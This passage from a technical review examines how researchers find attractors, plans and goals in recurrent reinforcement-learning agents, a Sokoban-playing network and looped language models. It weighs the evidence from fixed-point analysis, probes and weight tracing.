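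The evidence that the plan drives the agent's actions is good but incomplete. The output weights read the next move from the directions that represent the immediate future, as they would have to for the plan to affect behaviour. The perturbation test changed the route represented in the hidden state, but Jensen and colleagues did not report whether the agent then took the other route. Both routes also led to the same location, so the test did not change the planned destination. Perturbing the network to switch between routes with different destinations, and then recording the agent's moves, would test whether the stored destination affects its behaviour.

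There is much less evidence that the networks would still reach a target after the agent is disturbed. The return to the original route shows that the plan can recover from a push to the hidden state while the agent stands still. Jensen and colleagues did not move the agent off its route or add a wall partway through a trial. The changing mazes come closest to such a test, but the network received the wall positions before it had to act.

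How well an agent recovered would probably depend on its inputs. A network that no longer has the reward schedule may retain only its chosen route, which could be useless from a new location. Jensen and colleagues also trained networks that received the rewards throughout the trial, and these seemed to replan at every step, about four moves ahead. If something moved the agent, such a network would receive its new location and the remaining rewards, which would be enough information to plan a new route.

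## What changes when the network acts on its environment?

In the planning experiment, Jensen and colleagues pushed the hidden state while the agent stood still. Once an agent moves, its actions change what it observes next, so the hidden state alone no longer determines what happens. The object to analyse is then the joint state, which combines the hidden state h with the state of the environment s:

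h(t+1) = F(h(t), o(s(t)))

s(t+1) = G(s(t), a(h(t+1)))

Here o(s) is what the network observes, a(h) is the action it takes, and G is the rule by which the environment changes. Fixed points, basins and eigenvalues keep their definitions but now describe the pair (s, h). An open-loop analysis drops the second equation and holds s constant.

### Stability belongs to the loop

Suppose that each step of the heating controller closes a fraction g of the gap to 20 degrees, instead of always 30%. If we measure the hidden state and the temperature as deviations from their values at the target, the joint Jacobian has the rows (0, −1) and (0, 1 − g), so its eigenvalues are 0 and 1 − g. The eigenvalue 0 describes the network alone, while 1 − g exists only because the heating changes the room.

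| g | Eigenvalue of the isolated network | Other eigenvalue of the loop | Room temperature, starting from 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.5, 17.6, 18.3, and on towards 20 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 27.5, 8.8, 36.9, with ever wider swings |

In both cases the network has no memory and is stable on its own, but at g = 2.5 it is part of an unstable loop. A fixed-point search on the isolated hidden state could not distinguish the two cases.

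Some targets do require memory. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained recurrent networks to bring a sliding mass to rest at position 0. The network receives the position p but not the speed v, and its output changes the speed. Suppose it simply pushes back in proportion to the distance:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) − k p(t)

The eigenvalues are 1 ± i√k, with a magnitude of √(1 + k), which is above 1 for every positive k. At k = 0.04, the mass overshoots by more each time, and its swings grow 2.7-fold over 50 steps. If the network also subtracts 0.4 times the speed from its push, both eigenvalues become 0.8 and the mass comes to rest. The network has to infer the speed, but it can do so by remembering only its last observation and its last push.

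Ger and Barak's networks first learned to push against the position, which left the joint system unstable, and then their progress stalled. The plateau ended when changes in the recurrent weights let the networks infer the speed, and the largest eigenvalues of the joint system fell below 1 in magnitude. Ger and Barak had to track the eigenvalues of the joint system instead of the network's own to follow these stages.

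They also trained identical networks in open loop to copy a successful network's responses to random inputs. The copying error fell about tenfold overall, but partway through training the networks' error in steering the mass rose sharply. A network can therefore get better at matching a good controller on fixed inputs while getting worse at the task.

An analysis of a network trained by reward can still leave out the feedback between the network and its environment. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained by reward with networks trained on correct answers, using a version of the context task. The reward-trained networks often responded to weak evidence with oscillations that never exactly repeat, while the networks trained on correct answers almost always settled at fixed points. But Kononov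 and colleagues held the stimulus constant to find these attractors, so their result describes the networks alone.

### Agents that settle into cycles

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest closed-loop study of recurrent agents so far. Its agents learned to navigate random 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the 3-by-3 area around them, and to play games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The two training methods were evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights, and PPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement-learning algorithm. The networks were simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a more recent design.

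Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. When it reached the goal, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned. After a few attempts, the agents settled on a route and repeated it. Their hidden states then traced a closed loop, returning to within about 10^-5 of the same point after each episode. Li and colleagues found such loops with both training methods and all three designs.

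A closed loop is a limit cycle of the stable kind only if nearby trajectories converge to it. To test this, Li and colleagues ran each agent twice, with a tiny difference between the two runs, and measured the distance δ between their joint states at each step. The finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average rate at which this distance grows:

λ(t, K) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ log( δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k) ), summed from k = 0 to K − 1

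A negative value means the runs converge, and a positive value means they separate. For the heating controller, a long run gives −0.36 at g = 0.3 and +0.41 at g = 2.5. The sum has K terms, so an exact average would divide by K, but Li and colleagues used a K of 1,000, where the difference is only 0.1%. More importantly, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only the first and the last, so the indicator can't detect a deviation that grows twentyfold before it fades.

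In the three settings that Li and colleagues plotted, the indicator's values were concentrated below zero for trained agents and were above zero for networks with random weights. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect of every push also fades in a random network with small enough weights. The test may also reveal little about the loop between agent and environment. An agent in a maze has only four possible moves, so a tiny push to its hidden state usually won't change which ones it makes. The agent then visits the same squares and receives the same observations with or without the push, and the indicator measures only whether the push's effect fades when the network's inputs stay the same.

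Larger pushes are more informative. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state, most agents soon returned to their cycle. Recovery took much longer in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where the agent has to react to moving enemies or other fish, so its inputs repeat less exactly.

### Do the resets impose the rhythm?

The environment returns the agent to the same place after every episode, so if the agent repeats its route, its observations repeat too. A network in which the influence of past states fades will settle into the same rhythm as its inputs, so a cycle in its state may come from the environment. For example, a unit that follows h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + x(t) has a single fixed point and does not oscillate when its input is constant. If x alternates between 0 and 1, the unit ends up alternating between 2/3 and 4/3 from any starting state.

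Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most c < 1, then a period of T steps multiplies it by at most c^T, so all trajectories converge to one cycle. This explains why a forgetful network follows periodic inputs, but it assumes that the inputs are periodic, so it supports the objection as much as it supports their interpretation.

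Their better reply is that, in a cycle of the joint system, the network's actions must produce the observations that keep it on the cycle. To check this, they recorded the observations and actions from one episode of an agent's settled route. They then started the network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the recorded observations repeatedly for about 1,000 steps. They kept only the states that had settled into a closed loop and produced the recorded action at every step. Most of the loops were rejected because their actions would have taken the agent somewhere else.

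If the environment is deterministic, a loop that passes the check is a cycle of the joint system, because the actions lead to the observations and the observations maintain the loop. The check also shows that the inputs alone don't determine the hidden state. The same observations led to many different loops, depending on the starting state, so the echo index, in the terms of Ceni and colleagues, is well above 1. The network can therefore store information that its current observations don't supply. The proof's assumption can hold only in parts of the state space, since if it held everywhere, the network would have forgotten its starting state and ended up on one loop.

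However, the recorded observations include the jump from the goal back to the start, so the check leaves the resets in place. It also replays a recording instead of letting the network act, so it can't show that the agent would return to the cycle after a disturbance in the maze. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues disturbed the environment and saw the hidden state return to its loop. But a reset can produce this recovery on its own, because even an agent that fails one episode starts the next from the usual place. The recovery is informative only if the agent still reaches the goal in the same episode.

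The sign of the indicator suggests that the timing comes from the environment. An oscillator with its own smooth rhythm normally has a value near zero, because a push along the loop permanently shifts its timing, as with the drifting ring that Mo analysed. A clearly negative value means that small shifts in timing disappear too. Holding the agent at the goal for a random number of steps before each reset would test this directly. If the hidden state kept circling while the agent was held there, the network would be generating the rhythm itself.

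So the resets seem to be necessary for these cycles, but they don't determine which cycle the network follows. Li and colleagues studied only episodic tasks, and they acknowledge that agents in other settings may rely on fixed points or chaotic attractors instead.

ForageWorld, which Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, would be a good place to look for attractors. Its agents search a large arena for food and water, avoid predators and sleep, and they are not returned to the start while they survive. They first explore, then return directly to places where they found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode past and future positions from the hidden state, though in some experiments they had trained the network to output its position, which makes this less surprising. They did not look for attractors.

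### A route is not yet a goal

Li and colleagues also asked what the cycles represent. They turned each route into a map whose brightness fades with distance from the route, so that similar routes give similar maps. They reduced each cycle to its average hidden state. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the map's values and a weighted sum of the units' activities that rise and fall together across many routes. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7, in both mazes and games.

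For comparison, they generated random hidden states that produced the same actions as a trained agent. The correlations collapsed after the third pair. This is roughly what we should expect, because the average of such states depends mainly on how often each action occurs, and the frequencies of four possible moves give only three independent numbers. The comparison therefore shows that the cycles contain more than a count of moves. An untrained recurrent network that received the same observations would have been a harder baseline to beat, since its average state would also reflect what the agent saw along the route.

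The strongest evidence that agents use this information comes from an experiment on GRU agents in mazes. An agent that starts with an empty memory most often takes about 250 steps to settle on its best route. Li and colleagues instead started it with a hidden state taken from its settled cycle, and the peak moved to about 50 steps. They then repeated this with parts of the state randomized:

- When they kept only the directions that best matched behaviour and randomized the rest, the peak stayed at about 50 steps.
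- When they randomized only those directions and kept the rest, it returned to about 250.

This is good evidence that the stored content drives the agent's actions. We can't yet tell whether that content is a route, a map of the maze or the location of the goal, because any of these would let the agent skip exploring. Even the animal that walks down the corridor without looking could pass this test. If we returned it to the start after each trial, its hidden state could follow a stable cycle for each door, and giving it the right memory would send it to the right door at once.

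A more direct sign of a goal would be a record of how each small change in the situation would affect the outcome. In control theory, this is the gradient of the value function. The value function gives the highest total reward, or the lowest total cost, that the agent can still achieve from each state. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) looked for this gradient in recurrent networks trained to control simulated systems.

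If the heating controller's cost is the square of the gap, the gradient is proportional to w − 20. The hidden state, 20 − w, encodes this gradient perfectly, but so does the thermometer reading, so finding the gradient in the hidden state may only reflect the state of the environment. Leeftink and colleagues therefore tested whether the hidden state encodes the gradient better than a linear function of the environment's state can. On a stabilization task, most networks trained only on reward failed this test, while nearly all passed when training also rewarded them for encoding the gradient. This suggests that a network can learn to control a system without encoding the gradient in its hidden state, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

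### Attractors away from the goal

An analyst can map the joint dynamics completely if the world is small enough. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) does this for agents that move around a grid and receive their own location and the goal's as inputs. The networks have no memory, so for a given goal the agent's square is the entire joint state, and each square leads to exactly one next square. Every path must end at the goal, at another square where the agent gets stuck, or in a loop.

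Dash made 7,760 such maps. At least three quarters of the squares led to the goal in only 17.4% of the maps, and a different attractor captured at least half of the squares in 54.1%. The agents had trained for only 500 episodes, so well-trained agents would presumably do better. The maps still show that the attractor of an agent's joint dynamics can differ from the outcome it was trained to reach. The goal is an attractor by definition because the episode ends there, so the informative measure is the size of its basin.

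Dash predicted most failures with a quick local check, the fraction of squares next to the goal from which the agent steps onto it. If the fraction is zero, no path from elsewhere can reach the goal. On an 8-by-8 grid, Dash used a fraction of one half or less to predict which goals the agent would reach from under a quarter of starting squares, with 92% precision and 93% recall. Success is harder to predict locally, because another attractor can capture the agent far from the goal even when every neighbouring square leads to it. Similarly, a Jacobian can show that a fixed point is stable but not how large its basin is.

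In larger worlds, researchers have to sample states instead of mapping them all. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) start an agent from many random states and look for places other than the goal where the runs cluster. They then restart the agent from each one and measure how often it reaches the goal. The place is a trap if the agent never gets there, and only a slow stretch on the way if it always does. With this method, they found serious flaws in agents that looked successful by their reward.

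### Steady targets, chaotic movement

An agent can also pursue a target without settling into any regular pattern. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run counterpart of the finite-time indicator, for simulated bodies controlled by trained networks. For a cart that balances a pole, two of the three training algorithms gave negative exponents. For walking and running bodies, all three gave positive ones, although the agents earned high rewards. Two walkers whose torso angles initially differed by about a thousandth of a degree were moving quite differently after 50 steps.

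Young and Pugeault attribute this to the reward. The cart earns its reward by keeping the system in one place, which fixes every variable. A walker's reward depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, and many different leg movements can earn it. Its target is a large region of the joint state space, and its movements within that region can be chaotic.

The chaos isn't necessary for good performance. A later study, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), trained humanoid walkers further to follow the best recorded run. The exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.003, and the average reward rose slightly, from about 920 to 940. A regular gait should produce an exponent this close to zero.

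A test of whether an agent holds a target should therefore measure how deviations grow or shrink in the variables that define the target, such as torso height, as well as in the whole joint state. In their earlier study, Young and Pugeault applied the same measure to the reward. The measure was negative for the simple tasks but positive for the walkers, whose total reward could drop sharply after a tiny change to the starting position.

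## How does dynamical evidence compare with other ways of finding goals?

Researchers can also look for a network's goals without analysing its dynamics, by testing its behaviour, training probes on its activations, tracing its weights, or training a classifier to score how goal-directed it is. A recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a good case for comparing these methods with a fixed-point search, because researchers have already used probes and weights to work out much of how it plans.

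In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The network, DRC(3,3), has a hidden state consisting mainly of 96 board-sized grids, called channels, in three layers of 32. It updates all three layers three times per move, and at each update a square mostly influences its neighbours. In training, the network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 points per step.

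### What the probes found

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When the researchers edited the hidden state to change the probe's prediction, the network made the corresponding move 49% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions.

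Edits based on a probe for the next target worked only about 5% of the time, so the evidence was much better for a stored route than for a stored destination. However, that probe may have picked up a signal that the network doesn't use.

The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs points. Most of these cycles began in the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gives the network more time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo. To test this, they showed the network the same board six times before letting it move, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of waiting steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps.

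When the agent paces, it and the boxes return to where they were, but the hidden state doesn't, because the plan has improved in the meantime. Pacing is therefore easy to mistake for a limit cycle unless the analysis tracks the joint state of network and environment.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also found plans that influence the network's actions. These plans formed in a way that resembled a search working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for signs that the network compares the values of competing plans, and found none.

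### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read directly from the network's channels, without probes. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. In a "right" channel, for example, high activity on a square means that a box there will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later steps. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first box has passed.

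The weights build a plan in four stages:

1. **Starting.** Weights that respond to the image of the board activate path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** Weights called plan extension kernels spread this activity one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.
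3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This erases dead ends and lets another path grow.
4. **Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on each square, so a small lead for one path soon becomes a complete win.

Experiments support each part of this account. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Forcing the negative activity at the end of a path to be positive prevented pruning in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. On a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had similar path channels and kernels.

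Every step loses points, but the mechanism also shows that the network normally takes short paths because they connect first, not because it compares their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by inserting two unfinished paths into the hidden state, one of length 13 and one of length 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and took the longer one. Tests on ordinary levels would not have distinguished these two explanations.

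Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. The evidence that it plans is very strong, but the evidence that it stores a goal is weaker, because the board shows the targets at every step and the network doesn't need to remember them. Their account also doesn't explain when the network switches between boxes, or why small and seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan.

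### Why plans fade on larger boards

The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that it could solve long zig-zag levels on boards up to 15 by 15, but failed on larger ones no matter how much extra time it had. The later work found that it fails because activity in the path channels weakens as a path gets longer.

A simple chain of squares shows how this can happen. Suppose each square takes its activity from the previous one, multiplied by m, and the first square stays at 1:

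h_n(t+1) = m h_(n−1)(t)

The chain settles at h_n = m^n. If m is 0.85, the activity is 0.20 after 10 squares and 0.008 after 30. Waiting longer doesn't raise the activity, because the chain has already reached its fixed point. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises m to 1.02 and the activity after 30 squares to 1.8.

Taufeeque and colleagues did much the same to the real network. When they multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, it solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a different level at 40 by 40. At 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop, and activity elsewhere changed chaotically. (The paper's main text credits the factor of 1.4 with solving a 40-by-40 level, but its appendix describes this failure.)

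A fixed-point search on the chain would show the plan fading, because the activity at the fixed point shrinks from square to square. The eigenvalues would not show this, because they are all 0 for every m. In the real network, activity spreads in both directions between neighbouring squares, so it can feed back on itself. The eigenvalues should therefore depend on the weights and might help explain the chaos at 1.4.

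### What a fixed-point search could find

An analyst would search the Sokoban network for fixed points by holding the board constant and treating all the updates for one move as a single step. A finished plan should appear as a stable state or a slow point. On a board with two equally good routes, the suppression between channels should produce two attractors with a saddle between them, much like the competing routes in the spacetime attractor.

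The 2024 edits by Taufeeque and colleagues are consistent with this. They could lock the network into either of two equally good plans, but when they pushed it towards a worse plan and then stopped, it usually returned to a better one. This suggests two stable states in the first case and one in the second. However, each edit changed the plan on only one square, so the rest of the old plan may have caused the return.

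The search would be large but feasible. Each layer stores two numbers per channel for each square, which makes 19,200 numbers on a 10-by-10 board, so the Jacobian has about 369 million entries. On a 40-by-40 board, it would have 256 times as many.

A fixed-point search would miss most of how the plan forms, because the network extends and prunes the plan before it settles. The search would also return 19,200 unlabelled numbers, so an analyst could discover that two states compete without knowing that one means "down, then right". Each real move changes the board, so the fixed point would shift before the agent had carried out the plan.

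Some networks never settle at a fixed point even when they have solved the problem. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network that finds paths through mazes. On some mazes, its hidden state eventually alternated between two points or between two loops, yet its answer was correct. A standard search for fixed points would miss this, just as it would find only the unstable point at 0 for the one-unit memory with a weight of −2. Searching for states that repeat after two steps would find the alternation between two points.

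A network can also settle on a wrong answer. A second network studied by Knutson and colleagues consistently converged to a fixed point, but its accuracy fell on mazes larger than 59 by 59.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B using behaviour and probes. As grids grew from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, the share of optimal moves fell from 97% to 79%. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model responds to the structure of the task rather than superficial features of the layout.

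Objects that looked like goals did affect the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another test, where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without the key, but with only about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be chance.

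The probes recovered an imprecise map, putting the agent and the goal on exactly the right square in at least 80% of the smallest grids but no more than 40% of the largest. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often acted sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. This is plausible, but putting the goal in a different place on the map changes which moves are optimal, so some wrong moves would match the decoded map by chance. Overall, 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, slightly more than on the decoded one. The decoded map is therefore at best an approximation of whatever the model uses.

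Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activations recorded after the reasoning. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contain some information about later moves, but much less than the Sokoban network's do.

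### Scoring goal-directedness directly

Probes for a goal's location require someone to choose a candidate goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid this by asking whether a policy looks like the product of optimizing any reward at all. Imagine that a coin toss decides how we create a policy π. On heads, we draw a random reward function and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. On tails, we choose the actions at random. The policy's goal-directedness is then

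G(π) = P(π | heads) / P(π | tails) = p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the coin landed heads, given the policy. A trained classifier estimates p. If it returns 0.8, G is 4. A stricter version compares policies for sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with policies for rewards in every state. The idea is that sparse rewards require looking further ahead.

Xu and Rivera applied this to a language model by training versions of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some versions received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on one random token per text. A classifier trained on the models' activations could also tell the two kinds apart in versions trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed versions that received feedback on ten tokens between the two.

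This result is informative about training, but it is weak evidence about goals. A model that gets feedback on one token per text is still learning to predict text, so the classifier may have detected how sparse the feedback was rather than any difference in the models' goals.

A test on a simulated taxi gives another reason for doubt. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but their classifiers rated the altered policy about as goal-directed as the original. The classifiers seemed to respond to how often a policy stayed in the same state. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to know what such a classifier measures without agreed examples of goal-directed networks.

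### The methods side by side

| Method | Must someone name the target first? | Does it show how long the target lasts? | Does it show that the target drives actions? | Does it scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Yes | Only if the target goes out of sight | No, only which outcome the system reaches | Yes |
| Probes | Yes, with labelled examples | Only if repeated over time | Only with edits to the activations | Yes |
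| Goal-directedness classifiers | No | No | No | Yes, but their meaning becomes less clear |
| Tracing channels and weights | No, but someone must recognise what they represent | Yes | Yes, with edits | Poorly, because it takes much manual work |
| Fixed-point analysis | No | Yes | Only with pushes and a record of the actions that follow | Only for networks that update a state repeatedly, and at growing cost |

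Having to name the target is a serious limitation if the aim is to discover a goal nobody suspected. Arghal and colleagues learned about the key's attraction because they had put a key in the grid. Probes can also miss information that is present in another form, as Rajcic and Søgaard's failed probes of network weights illustrate.

The two main cases also provide different amounts of evidence about persistence. GPT-OSS-20B receives the whole grid, including the goal, before every move, so it doesn't need to store the goal between moves. The Sokoban network also receives its targets as input, but erasing the memory in its path channels severely impairs it, so it clearly depends on a plan from earlier steps.

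Causal tests also vary in strength. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues that one edit to a recurrent state should set off the whole intended trajectory, and that random edits and edits towards the wrong target should not have the same effect. The main Sokoban tests measured whether an edit changed the next action, an easier standard to meet.

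A failed edit can also be misleading. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that in small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models), edits to the main stream of activations between layers worked for recalling facts but not for planning. The method may therefore explain why Arghal and colleagues' single-layer edits failed in all 456 runs. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) makes finer edits. It transplants the outputs of individual attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in a text) to find heads that encode a goal and to steer the model towards a chosen sub-goal.

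Dynamical analysis can measure how firmly a network holds a state, which a probe's accuracy at one moment can't show. In the Sokoban network, it could show how long a chosen route would last without further moves, how large a push would replace it, and whether the old route would return afterwards. Two networks might represent a route equally clearly, but one might lose it after five steps while the other keeps it until a push replaces it.

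Dynamical analysis doesn't show what a network's state represents. Finding two attractors on a board with two equally good routes would show that the network had made a choice and how stable that choice was. The analyst would still need probes or the path channels to learn that the choice was between routes.

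## Does the method work on language models?

Fixed-point analysis needs a network that applies the same update map again and again, and most language models don't. They are ordinary transformers, which pass their activations through a stack of layers that each have their own weights:

h₁ = F₁(h₀), h₂ = F₂(h₁), and so on up to the last layer

Even if an analyst found a state that layer 12 leaves unchanged, layer 13 would still change it. The model also has only a few dozen layers, so the activations don't go through a long series of updates in which they could settle.

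The model runs the same stack of layers for every token it writes. From one token to the next, it carries over the text and a cache of numbers called keys and values. Each layer computes these for every token, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens. The cache grows with each token, so the full state can never return to an earlier value.

The text also serves as the model's memory. In the corridor example, the light goes out and the animal has to remember it. If a prompt asks for a story that ends in Paris, the request normally stays in the text, so the model can look it up at every token instead of holding it in a stable state.

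Three other maps do repeat, and researchers have looked for attractors in all of them:

| Repeated map | State | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| A looped block of layers | The activations for the current text | The text |
| An encode–decode cycle | A compressed code for an image or other input | The weights alone |
| The step from one text to the next | The whole text | The instruction, such as "paraphrase this" |

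### Pushing an ordinary transformer off course

An experimenter can disturb the activations at one layer and check whether later layers undo the change, even without a repeated map. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes such a test, with the disturbance applied about an eighth of the way through the layers. It turned a narrow group of directions, closely tied to the next-token prediction, almost completely away from where they had pointed. By the second-to-last layer, the error had shrunk to between 0.19 and 1.72 degrees in seven models that use all their weights for every token. In GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the error was 4.7 degrees, and up to about 30 degrees on a more varied set of prompts.

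A simpler explanation for this apparent pull of an attractor is that each layer adds its output to a running sum, so later layers can shrink an angle without correcting anything. Suppose a disturbance turns a component of size 1 by 90 degrees, and the later layers then add 50 in the original direction, as they would have done anyway. The angle falls to 1.1 degrees, although the whole disturbance is still there.

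The result also depends on which layer is perturbed. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), activations that were pushed off their usual path at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards it much more reliably than those pushed off at layer 31, near the end of the stack.

### A block that settles while its layers cycle

Looped language models suit the method much better. They run one block of layers several times on the same text before they produce the next token. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined four of them:

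| Model | Layers in the loop | Typical loops in training | Adds the input again at each loop? | Settles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No, it drifts |

Each model processed 256 maths problems with their solutions, looping 128 times. For every layer, the experiment measured the distance between the activations after each loop and those after loop 128. In three models, this distance fell very quickly.

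The distance has to reach zero at loop 128 whatever the model does, so only an early fall is evidence of settling. A state that moved 0.01 per loop in a straight line would start 1.27 away and still be 0.64 away at loop 64.

Each layer in the settled models had a different fixed point, so the activations kept moving around a cycle within the block. For example, in a block of two layers, the first might turn x into 0.5x + 3 and the second might turn x into 0.5x. Starting from 0, the values are 3 and 1.5 in the first loop, 3.75 and 1.88 in the second, and 3.94 and 1.97 in the third. The state approaches 4 after the first layer and 2 after the second. An analyst who records the state only once per loop sees a fixed point and misses the continuing alternation between 4 and 2, which shows up when the state is recorded after every layer.

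Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the whole block has a fixed point, then so does the same loop of layers started from any other layer. These are fixed points of the whole loop, not of the single layers. In the example, the first layer alone would leave 6 unchanged and the second would leave 0 unchanged, but the network never settles at either value.

The states of a few tokens never settle. Earlier work on Huginn had found some that orbit or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues counted such tokens over a whole test set of maths problems, and they made up about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens. A long system prompt describing a thoughtful persona raised this to 0.14%, compared with 0.05% for a padding prompt of the same length. The exact figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye.

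### Why the input has to come back at each loop

To separate the effect of design from that of training, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights. None was stable unless it received the input again at every loop. With this repeated input, most designs settled, but the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps (which rescale the activations) did not.

Part of the explanation lies in how much of the old state each loop carries over:

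x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

Here e is the embedded text, A and B are matrices, and R is everything nonlinear that the layers add. With the repeated input, A is a learned matrix that can shrink the old state; otherwise it is the identity matrix, which carries the old state over in full. The spectral radius of A (the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues) was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 in two similar models, and 0.24 in Huginn.

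These numbers don't by themselves establish that the loop is stable, because A isn't the Jacobian of the whole loop. A unit that follows h(t+1) = 0.48h(t) + tanh(2h(t)) has an A of 0.48, but the slope of its full map at zero is 2.48, so small deviations from zero grow. The equation also doesn't strictly apply to Huginn, which normalizes its running sum.

A training experiment by Blayney and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced A. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ at 0.25, the models behaved consistently for up to 128 loops. With ρ at 1, the activations kept growing, and the models' predictions got worse when they ran more loops than in training.

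Because the input returns at each loop, a looped model can also forget where it started and still settle somewhere different for each text.

### The dispute over whether to want fixed points

Some developers build looped models that don't rely on fixed points. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) run each layer twice in a row before moving on to the next, which leaves hardly any trajectory to analyse. They limit the looping because looping N times multiplies the training computation by about N, and a model with N times as many parameters usually makes better use of that computation. Their 20-billion-parameter model outperformed an ordinary 30-billion-parameter one that took about as long to train.

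*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also argues for fixed points on grounds of efficiency. A looped model normally caches keys and values for every loop. If the state has settled, those from the last loop should be enough. The paper's models loop a two-layer block five times between one opening and one closing layer, so keeping only the last loop's keys and values for that block reduces the cache from 12 sets per token to 4.

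The accuracy lost with the smaller cache depends on how the model was trained. One 1.6-billion-parameter model always used exactly five loops in training, and its score on maths problems fell from 50.6% to 21.2% with the smaller cache. Another model trained with a varying number of loops and adjusted the distribution of that number as it learned. It scored 47.9% on the maths problems with the smaller cache, and its average over seven other tests was within 0.4 points of its own full-cache result. So a model trained to tolerate the smaller cache can make the threefold saving with little loss of accuracy, although the five-loop model with a full cache is still 2.7 points better at maths.

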